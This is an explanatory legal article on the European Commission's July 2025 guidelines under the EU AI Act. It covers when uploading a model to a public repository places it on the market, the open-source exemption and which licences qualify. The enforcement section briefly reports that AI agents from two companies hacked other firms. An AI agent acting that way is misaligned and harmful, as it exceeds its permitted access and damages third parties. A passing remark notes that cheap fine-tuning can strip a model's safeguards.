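# The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI: repository uploads and the open-source exemption

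## The guidelines, the law behind them and what the exemption changes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets one chapter of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. That chapter places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, on the EU market. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines also cover developers who give their models away. They list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and they explain which licences and business models keep a release within the Act's open-source exemption, which removes some of the paperwork.

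Many free releases consist of open weights, which are trained model parameters that anyone can download, whatever the licence says. Parameters are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. The exemption also requires that the licence qualify as free and open-source, that the developer not monetise the model, and that information on its architecture and use be public.

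### Whom the law binds

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page divides these into four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with minimal or no risk. Chapter V of the Act covers the models inside these systems. One model can be used in hundreds of products, and the people who build those products need to know what it can and cannot do.

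The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many kinds of application. Developers cannot check that definition by calculation, so the European Commission added an indicator in the guidelines. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate language (including computer code and speech), or images or video from text. This threshold is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters, the size mentioned in the Act's preamble, on a large amount of data.

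The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, so it allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. An unusually versatile model below the threshold may still be covered. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation. It had based the earlier value partly on several smaller models from academic groups and research non-profits, which it decided were not representative of the models the law should cover.

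The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Placing a model on the EU market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those based inside it once their models are on the EU market. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office.

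A developer who modifies another developer's model usually doesn't take on a provider's obligations. The Commission treats them as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the new provider's obligations cover only the modification.

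### Five duties, three of which the exemption removes

Article 53(1) contains four duties, in points (a) to (d), and Article 54 adds another for providers based outside the EU. The European Commission describes what each involves on its Q&A page about the guidelines.

Point (a) requires a provider to keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training process, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. The AI Office can request it at any time, including on behalf of national authorities. Point (b) requires the provider to prepare separate documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and to offer it without waiting for a request. It covers the model's intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, and the technical requirements for integration. Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding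 and respecting notices that rights holders use to opt their works out of automated data mining. Point (d) requires a public summary of the content used for training. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market.

| Duty | Model not placed on the EU market | Placed, with the exemption | Placed, without the exemption |
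|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, Article 54 | No | No | Yes, for providers outside the EU |

A model kept in-house does not always belong in the column for models not placed on the market, because the Commission also treats internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warned companies against assuming that a model they never release is out of scope.

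In paragraphs 73 to 75 of the guidelines, the European Commission explains the limits of the exemption. Open models support research and growth, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use has already made the model fairly transparent, so requiring the same information again in a file would add little. But the published material does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the exemption does not remove the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary.

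This reasoning fits the documentation for companies building on the model better than it fits the documentation for authorities. Like the training data, energy use and the details of the training process are not visible in a file of weights, yet an exempt provider does not have to record them for the AI Office. Transparency therefore cannot justify that part of the exemption. The remaining justification is the wish to encourage open releases, a policy choice that the legislators stated in the Act's preamble.

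No provider of a systemic-risk model gets the exemption, whatever the licence. Systemic-risk models are general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider then has all the duties in the table's last column, and Article 55 also requires it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can contest the classification, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

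### An example release

Suppose a small company has trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments into which developers cut text) and wants to publish the weights. It first has to estimate its training compute. For large language models of the common dense transformer type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission gives this approximation in the annex to the guidelines:

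C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter for each token as the model makes a prediction, and four more as the training program corrects the parameters. For the example release:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

That is about seven times the indicator for a general-purpose model and about one fourteenth of the threshold for a systemic-risk model. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, and an error of that size would not put the model below the indicator or above the threshold. With the same number of parameters, the model would have reached the indicator at about 2 trillion training tokens and the threshold at about 208 trillion.

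The company can check the result against its hardware records using the annex's second formula, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, the example model needs about 400,000 chip-hours, or 33 days on 512 chips. A company that recorded ten times as many chip-hours would have reason to recheck its token count.

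For the lower threshold, the company counts the compute that directly updated the model's parameters. For the upper threshold, it must also count compute used to improve the model in other ways, such as generating synthetic training data that it has not made public. This includes compute used to generate samples it later discarded. It may leave out compute that someone else used to train a larger model from which its own model learned. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a very large one and still stay far below 10^25.

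So the example model is very likely a general-purpose AI model without systemic risk. Once the company places the model on the market, the company needs a copyright policy and a training summary, whether or not the exemption applies. The exemption determines whether the company also needs the two sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative. Another developer who fine-tuned the model would become a provider only after using about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or some 5 trillion further tokens. Few people who adapt a small open model use close to that much compute.

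### What authority the guidelines have

The guidelines do not bind providers. The European Commission acknowledges at the start of the text that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. It adds that it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, and that each case will still need its own assessment. A provider may therefore read the Act differently, but the Commission can fine it, and the provider may have to go to court to prevail. This gives the guidelines considerable practical force for a company the size of the one in the example.

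The Commission consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and showed a draft to the member states on 30 June. It also took advice from a pool of experts at the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. The final text, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), followed on 18 July and is now available in all 24 official EU languages on its publication page.

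Two sets of official answers to frequently asked questions accompany the guidelines. The set already cited summarises the guidelines in plain language for providers. The other belongs to the AI Act Service Desk, a help service for the whole Act, where the European Commission collects questions from webinars and stakeholders and updates its answers. Neither set is law, but both are useful where the guidelines are terse, and one answer addresses whether an open-source release can count as placing on the market.

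The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience, new technology or Court rulings. The July 2025 text was still current when enforcement began a year later. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, from late July 2026, lists the guidelines among its references. The release also describes the AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. While that law was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

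### Enforcement as of December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

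Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* kept this date after the Omnibus. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long initial phase that gives a model its general abilities) as the same model. So if the example company had first published its model in June 2025, an improved version released today under a new name could still benefit from the later deadline. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them to undo past actions where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary.

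The European Commission promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" in the guidelines. The AI Office prefers informal contact while a provider is still training its model, and it expects cooperation even in formal proceedings, for instance through structured dialogues about compliance. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. On 24 August the AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes that the questions presupposed that providers had already checked their models against the criteria, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. An exempt provider would have no such documentation to send, and would presumably have to show that its release qualifies for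 the exemption.

The AI Office has limited capacity. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new enforcement team at 38 people, and Lawfare cited a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Much of the office's attention so far has gone to the largest developers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such cases. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, and campaigners had urged EU leaders in an open letter to the European Council to ensure that enforcement goes on to evaluations,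 market removal and fines. No enforcement action over an open-weight release has become public, so nobody has yet tested the Commission's reading of the exemption in a contested case.

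## When uploading a model to a public repository places it on the EU market

The example company's model is general-purpose, so the company must next determine whether publishing the weights would place the model on the EU market. If not, the company has none of the duties and can choose any licence. Under Article 3(9) and (10) of the AI Act, the test is whether the upload is the first supply of the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Offering the model for public download usually counts as first supply on the EU market, but it is harder to say whether it is done in the course of a commercial activity.

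### First supply, on the EU market

EU product law developed these terms for physical goods. The European Commission (2024) explains in slides that each individual product can be placed on the EU market only once, so two toasters from the same production line count separately. A downloadable file has no individual copies in that sense, so for ordinary software the Commission looks at the version, as in its July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a finished version is placed on the market when it is first supplied, and later downloads don't count as new placements. For general-purpose models the unit is larger still, since everything one provider develops from the same large pre-training run counts as one model.

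The first supply can therefore come before the upload. Suppose the example company sold EU customers access to its model in March through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. If it then published the weights in September, it placed the model on the market in March. An upload can also count as supply before anyone in the EU downloads the file. EDANA, a trade association for makers of nonwoven fabrics, writes in its guidelines on EU product safety law that supply includes any offer that could lead to actual supply of an existing product.

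Under the European Commission's Blue Guide (2022), the general guide to EU product rules, an online offer needs some connection with the EU. The rules cover a website that "directs its offer to the Union market" and has an ordering and shipping system. A model repository ships nothing and offers its files worldwide. The Commission's AI Act guidelines still make it hard for a developer in Canada, for example, to argue that its download page is not directed at the EU. If a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and another company then puts it into a system on the EU market, the Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU. A developer who says nothing about the EU should therefore assume that a worldwide download reaches it.

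### The repository example

Recital 97, one of the non-binding explanations in the Act's preamble, names libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market. The Commission expanded this list to nine examples in paragraph 53 of its guidelines. One is a model's first upload to "a public catalogue, hub, or repository" for direct download on the EU market. A hub is a website, such as Hugging Face, where developers upload models for anyone to download.

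Under paragraph 51, the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. When different people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. Because the Act's definition of a provider also covers individuals, the coordinator of a loose volunteer project could have a provider's duties for the whole group's work.

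In paragraph 54 of the guidelines, the European Commission states that the nine examples require case-by-case assessment in line with the Blue Guide and the Act's definitions, and those definitions require a commercial activity. The examples themselves don't mention this requirement. The explanation in the Commission's *General FAQ* doesn't either, and describes placing on the market as making a model available there for the first time, whether by download or by other means. Someone who read only the examples and the FAQ would therefore conclude that every first upload counts.

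The AI Act Service Desk's answer is more cautious than the example. In the version available in April 2026, the European Commission wrote that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market" and that commercial supply can be free of charge. "Can" implies that some releases do not constitute a placing on the market. Treating every upload as a placement is a sensible precaution for a company, but it overstates the law, because the Commission cannot use an example to remove a condition that the legislators wrote into the Act.

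### Whether free sharing is a commercial activity

Within weeks of the guidelines, Hugging Face published a reading that differs from the Commission's example in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). The company wrote the guide with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, according to MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025). Hugging Face calls the limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question". It thinks that the term probably does not cover individual hobbyists, and that it does not automatically cover models that developers share on a hub under an open licence without monetising them.

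Hugging Face relies partly on the Blue Guide, which defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, something a non-profit can also do. Whether a supply counts depends on how regular it is, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. In principle, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count. This part of the argument is strong, because the Commission referred developers to the Blue Guide in paragraph 54 of the guidelines. The Commission wrote the Blue Guide mainly for goods such as toys and lifts, but noted that its definitions might be relevant to other EU product laws. The same factors already apply to digital products under the EU's general product safety law, as the UK government explains in its guidance *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety*.

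The other support is recital 18 of the Cyber Resilience Act, under which supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. The European Commission repeats this position on its web page about that law and open source. Hugging Face acknowledges that the wording is probably not binding for interpreting the AI Act, but suggests that a similar approach may apply.

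If releasing an AI model without monetising it never counted as commercial, the open-source exemption would be pointless. Only someone who supplies a model commercially is a provider, and the exemption is for providers who do not monetise their models. A developer who met that condition would therefore not be a provider and would need no exemption. The legislators' decision to keep the copyright policy and training summary requirements for open-source providers would also have almost no effect. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless.

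Hugging Face makes the weaker claim that such sharing is not automatically commercial. Its table lists OLMo 2 as an example of an open model that needs a copyright policy and a training summary. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that gives its models away, so Hugging Face evidently accepts that a free release, even from a non-profit, can count as placing a model on the market.

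The exemption makes sense if monetisation and commercial activity are separate questions. A company can take nothing in exchange for a model and still have business reasons for giving it away. Under the Commission's 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Orrick, supplying software free of charge generally does not place it on the market. It can do so, however, if the supplier uses the software to monetise other products or services, or if users must let the supplier process their personal data for purposes beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Offering separate paid support is not enough on its own. A December 2023 draft of the law, quoted in Mitchell's *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), already listed a software platform through which the manufacturer monetised other services as one sign of commercial supply.

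The comparison works less well for companies. Under the guidance that Orrick summarises, a company that offers free and paid versions of nearly the same software does not place the free version on the market, but it still has duties for that version as a steward, which is a separate role. The AI Act has no such role for general-purpose models. Its rules for these models regulate only the provider, according to the European Commission's Service Desk answers, so a company that was not a provider would have no duties under them.

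The AI Act guidelines also appear to differ from the Cyber Resilience Act on free and paid versions. The Commission accepts that a provider can sell a premium version beside a free one and keep the exemption. This implies that the free version is on the market, because otherwise the question of an exemption would not arise. The Commission has said it may publish guidance on how the two laws interact. For now, an individual or a small non-profit has a stronger argument under the Cyber Resilience Act than a company does.

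### Excluding the EU

A developer who does not want the duties can try to keep the model off the EU market, but another company, the integrator, may build the model into its own AI system. Under paragraphs 57 to 59 of the European Commission's guidelines, the developer is the provider if it first supplies the model to an integrator on the EU market. If it first supplies the model elsewhere, it becomes the provider when the integrator brings its system to the EU.

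If a developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems meant for the EU market, whoever integrates the model into such a system becomes the model's provider instead. The integrator would then need to publish a summary of training data it has probably never seen, which could be very difficult. This rule is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(3), which defines a provider as someone who developed the model or had it developed. An integrator that only downloaded the weights did neither, and it could raise that objection in court if the Commission fined it.

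The Commission wrote this rule for models first supplied outside the EU, but uploading a model to a public hub makes it available inside and outside the EU at the same time. If a developer adds a licence term forbidding use in the EU but leaves the download open to everyone, the developer could point to the Blue Guide, since an offer that forbids use in the EU is hardly directed at users there. EDANA likewise writes that supply counts only if the product is intended for end use on the EU market. But the developer still lets anyone in the EU download the model, so the exclusion is not obviously unequivocal.

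Blocking downloads from the EU as well would make the exclusion more credible. But it would not stop someone elsewhere from uploading an unaltered copy to another site, and the Commission does not say in the guidelines who the provider would be if that copy reached the EU.

A developer that excludes the EU market also loses the open-source exemption, which requires a licence that lets anyone obtain and use the model. If the exclusion failed, the developer would have the full set of duties. Excluding the EU is therefore often not worth the risk for a model that could qualify for the exemption, because the only further duties a successful exclusion would remove are the copyright policy and the training summary.

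### Four uploads

A hobbyist who trains a model at home and publishes it once has the best case for staying outside the rules, because the Blue Guide treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as non-commercial in principle. Being a private individual is not by itself enough. The law firm Cooley (2022) noted that the 2022 Blue Guide dropped earlier guidance that sales between consumers are generally not commercial. A hobbyist who releases a new model every month to advertise paid consulting would look more like a business.

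A donation button should matter less. Orrick reports that, under the Cyber Resilience Act guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed costs, unless users must in effect donate to get access. Few hobbyists will need these arguments for a model trained from scratch, because reaching the indicator for a general-purpose model would take about 56,000 hours, or more than six years, on one of the chips in the earlier example.

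A university laboratory can rely on the same test of commercial activity and also on Article 2(6), which exempts models from the whole Act if their developers made them and put them into service solely for scientific research and development. Hugging Face applies this exemption to work "primarily aimed" at releasing a model and its data as a scientific artefact, which is looser than the Act's requirement of a sole purpose. A laboratory that published a model both to document an experiment and to attract industrial partners might meet Hugging Face's description but not the Act's requirement. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping, but only until the developer places them on the market.

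If the laboratory chooses a research-only licence, it can more easily argue that the model exists solely for research, but it cannot use the open-source exemption if that argument fails. An open licence preserves the exemption but lets companies build products on the model, which makes a sole research purpose harder to show. The laboratory can reply that Article 2(6) concerns its own reasons for developing the model, not what others later do with it. The article's wording supports that reply, but neither the guidelines nor the Service Desk answers settle the point. A laboratory that wants to be safe can use an open licence and prepare the copyright policy and training summary anyway.

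The example company wants to give its weights away so that developers get used to the model and later pay for its hosted service. Under the Blue Guide's factors, this is very likely a commercial activity, even if no one ever pays for the weights, because the company supplies the model in a business-related context to win customers. The Cyber Resilience Act comparison doesn't help the company much, because it is using the free model to sell another service. The company should treat the upload as placing the model on the market and prepare the copyright policy and training summary beforehand.

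Suppose, finally, that an independent developer downloads the company's model, fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens and uploads the result under a new name. The formula from the annex to the guidelines gives the compute used:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^20 operations

The fine-tuning uses one five-hundredth of the 2.4 × 10^23 operations at which the Commission's one-third rule of thumb would make the developer a provider, so the developer has no duties for the result, even if it is for sale. If the developer did not know the original compute and could not estimate it, the Commission would instead use a third of the general-purpose indicator, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. The fine-tuning would still use only about one seventieth of that. Someone who uploads an unchanged copy of the company's model isn't a provider either, because that person neither developed the model nor had it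 developed. If the developer did the fine-tuning on the company's behalf, however, the result would count as another version of the company's model.

The one-third figure is only an indicator of a significant change in the model. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards while using very little compute, so important changes can fall below the threshold. The Commission reasons that a modification above the threshold probably involved a lot of new data, which is relevant to the copyright policy and the training summary. This is a better reason for including large modifications than for excluding small ones. In the *General FAQ*, the Commission nevertheless presents the figure as the rule, writing that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. Someone publishing an ordinary fine-tune can reasonably rely on that assurance.

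## Which licences qualify as free and open-source

The example company wants to publish its weights and keep the exemption. For this, Article 53(2) of the AI Act requires a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The article does not explain those terms, and AI developers disagree about what "open-source" means, so the European Commission set out its own test in paragraphs 76 to 84 of the guidelines.

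A model without a licence does not qualify, even if it is uploaded to a well-known hub, because the Commission understands a licence as a grant of permissions on specified terms. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of Hugging Face, suggests that some publishers report nothing about compliance because they rely on the exemption. They may often be wrong to rely on it, since earlier research found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model.

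### The four rights and the terms that remove them

Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may still take reasonable safety and security measures, such as verifying who its users are, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

"Use" means that the provider will not rely on its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or charge them for using it. In paragraph 80, the Commission accepts only two kinds of restriction. A licence may require users to credit the developer (attribution), and it may require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to do so under the same or comparable terms (share-alike).

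Modification means that anyone may alter the model, again without payment or other restrictions. Distribution means that people who have the model may pass it on, usually on condition that they credit the authors and keep the copyright notice. They should also be able to release a modified version under different terms, even closed commercial ones, unless a share-alike term prevents it. So a licence can qualify whether it keeps modified versions open or lets others close them, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*

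A licence that lacks any of the four rights does not qualify. In paragraph 83 the Commission gives four examples of disqualifying terms:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions that depend on user numbers, such as needing a further licence above a certain number of monthly users;
- requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific uses.

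A licence that forbids using the model to train competing models very probably does not qualify. The Commission does not list that term, but the term restricts use for reasons unrelated to attribution, share-alike or safety. A licence that is free for academics but not for companies has a further problem, because the Commission also treats that arrangement as monetisation.

### Restrictions for safety

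Many AI developers attach an acceptable-use policy, which lists things users must not do with the model, such as designing weapons. Paragraph 80 does not allow such a policy. In paragraph 84, however, the Commission writes that a licence must "generally permit use for any purpose" but may include specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that don't unfairly target particular users.

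Hugging Face's guide lists acceptable-use restrictions among the terms that disqualify a licence, citing paragraph 83, but treats paragraph 84 as an exception that may permit proportionate safety restrictions. This is imprecise, because the Commission doesn't mention acceptable-use policies in paragraph 83. The guide also says the exception covers domains where the licensor believes there could be a significant risk, but the Commission requires objective criteria, so a sincere belief is not enough.

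Law firms have done less to reconcile the two paragraphs. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the final version added the safety terms but does not discuss how they fit with paragraph 80. Slaughter and May describes the general rule against restricting use but omits the safety exception. A developer who relied on that summary alone might drop a policy that the Commission would accept.

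Paragraph 84 is better read as an exception, because it would otherwise have no effect. The Commission is also very unlikely to have meant paragraph 80 literally. Under Apache 2.0, one of the most widely used open-source licences, users lose their patent licence if they sue someone for patent infringement over the licensed work. This is neither an attribution nor a share-alike requirement, but nobody suggests that it disqualifies Apache 2.0.

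Even so, it is hard to tell which acceptable-use policies qualify. A ban on designing biological weapons fits the exception easily, but a ban on all sexual content or on criticising the developer does not. The Commission does not explain whether one excessive term disqualifies an otherwise acceptable policy, so a cautious developer would assume that it does. A policy that the developer can rewrite at any time is also risky, because nobody can judge whether future restrictions will be specific and proportionate.

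A licence that makes users impose the same restrictions on anyone who receives a modified version raises another difficulty. Under paragraph 82, people should be able to release modified versions on their own terms, subject to the restrictions that paragraph 80 allows. The Commission does not mention the safety restrictions of paragraph 84 in paragraph 82. A developer could argue that a requirement to pass them on is a kind of share-alike term, but this argument is untested.

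The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects all acceptable-use policies. It says in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* that they conflict with rule 6 of that definition, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. It also considers them unenforceable, because users can remove or ignore them. Early drafts of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps providers show compliance, would have made such policies mandatory. After the Open Source Initiative and others objected, the drafters made them optional in March 2025.

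The Court of Justice could reject the safety exception if it gave "free and open-source licence" its usual meaning in software. For now, a developer with a narrow policy can point out that the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The parliamentarians' letter and the changes to the draft

Much of the dispute over licences concerned Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. Eighteen were social democrats, and the rest came from other groups, including the centre-right, the liberals, the Greens and the Left. In the letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), hosted on the Open Source Initiative's website, the members complained that a few very large companies called their AI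 open-source while restricting its use.

The parliamentarians' example was Meta, which, according to the letter, prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems and required anyone who built a highly successful system on it to negotiate a special licence. Meta had already relaxed the training ban in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, allowing such training if the new model's name began with "Llama", but it kept the special licence requirement for successful businesses. The parliamentarians also objected that companies withheld code and information about training data. They asked the Commission to clarify that such systems could not count as open-source under the Act.

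Twelve days later, the AI Office (2025) opened its consultation on the guidelines. The draft already allowed no restrictions on use beyond attribution and distribution under comparable terms. A licence like Llama's would therefore have failed, but readers had to infer this. The final text includes the list of disqualifying terms, and its example of a user threshold closely matches the special licence in the letter.

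Other changes made the exemption easier to get. The draft required access to be free of any restriction, whereas the final text allows user verification and makes an exception for safety terms. The Commission also relaxed its position on paid technical support, which the draft had generally treated as monetisation.

The guidelines do not mention the letter, so its influence is uncertain. The Commission gave the parliamentarians a clear answer on commercial restrictions like Meta's, but it did not make access to code or training data a condition. The safety exception also differs from what they said Parliament had decided, which was to exempt AI that anyone could use "without restrictions on user or use case".

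### Four licences under the test

The Commission doesn't approve or reject any licence by name in this part of the guidelines. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from its criteria, and some are much more certain than others.

| Licence | Terms that matter | Likely verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | All four rights, if users keep the required notices | Qualifies | Inference; Hugging Face agrees |
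| Meta's Llama licence, as the letter of April 2025 describes it | Special licence for highly successful systems | Does not qualify | Inference from the user-threshold example in paragraph 83; Hugging Face lists Llama 3-8B as not exempt |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M, a responsible-AI licence | Bans on certain uses, which also apply to modified versions | Doubtful | Inference from paragraphs 80, 82 and 84 |
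| Apertus 1.5 | Apache 2.0, plus an acceptable-use policy that users accept before downloading | Depends on the policy | Inference from paragraphs 79, 80 and 84 |

The example company can choose Apache 2.0 or MIT with little risk. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright and permission notice. Apache 2.0 also requires people who pass on the work to include the licence and mark the files they changed. Hugging Face expects both to qualify, along with OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models.

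Responsible-AI licences are open licences with a list of forbidden uses. CreativeML Open RAIL-M, known since 2022 as the licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion, forbids exploiting or harming minors, which fits the safety exception. It also forbids using the model to provide medical advice, which may not be proportionate because the ban covers harmless general advice as well as dangerous mistakes. Anyone who distributes a modified version must impose the same restrictions, which raises the problem with paragraph 82.

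Apertus is a harder case, because its licence and its acceptable-use policy are separate documents. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS develop this family of language models, and they released version 1.5 under Apache 2.0 in July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* page on Hugging Face requires users to log in, accept both the licence and the policy, and share an email address and username before they can download the weights. These steps record users' assent and let the team send them updates, according to the October technical report *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

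The case for the exemption is that Apache 2.0 contains no ban on particular uses. In *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum about the previous version, a participant argued that someone who accepts the policy can pass on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0 alone, so the recipients would not have to accept the policy. If that is right, people can obtain and use Apertus under only the Apache terms, although not from the original page. However, some copies still come with extra conditions. The developer of *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion, also asks users to accept both documents.

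On the other hand, paragraph 79 concerns access, and anyone who refuses the policy cannot get the model from its provider. The Commission would probably look at everything the provider requires, because a company could otherwise publish under Apache 2.0 and ban commercial use in a separate policy. The login could count as user verification, but the policy's terms would have to fit the safety exception. Another participant in the forum thread pointed to a clause in the previous version's policy that made users indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL against claims arising from their use of the model. A clause like that protects the developers from liability and has little to do with public safety, so it would be hard to justify under paragraph 84. Collecting email addresses raises a separate question about monetisation.

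The size of the model does not rule out the exemption. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of pretraining, including its predecessor's, so the Commission's formula gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 operations

That is about 70 per cent of the threshold for a systemic-risk model, before counting later training stages. Losing the exemption would probably affect the Apertus team less than most developers. Xu and colleagues report that the team already publishes a training summary and a document on transparency and copyright, though they do not claim that these satisfy any legal obligation. If the release counts as placing the model on the market, the team would also need a representative in the EU, because Switzerland is not a member.

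### Whether open-source AI should include the training data

The example company could qualify by publishing its weights under Apache 2.0 with the required information on architecture and use, while keeping its training data and code secret. The Open Source Initiative would not call that open-source AI. Its Open Source AI Definition, which its board approved in October 2024, also requires the code used to train the model and create the dataset. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), developers must also publish the complete training data or, if they cannot distribute it, information detailed enough to reproduce it.

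Its policy analyst Maris, in *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, calls the Act's exemption imprecise and says that companies have exploited it for openwashing, or presenting a product as more open than it is. Anyone who builds on a model may need to check its training data for bias, copyright problems or personal data, and the weights don't show these. The parliamentarians made the same argument in their letter on behalf of small companies.

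The Commission has good legal grounds for not making the exemption depend on publishing training data or code. Article 53(2) sets no such condition, and the Commission cannot add conditions to the Act through guidelines. The legislators also kept a separate duty for exempt providers to publish a training summary, which would add little if the exemption already required the full dataset.

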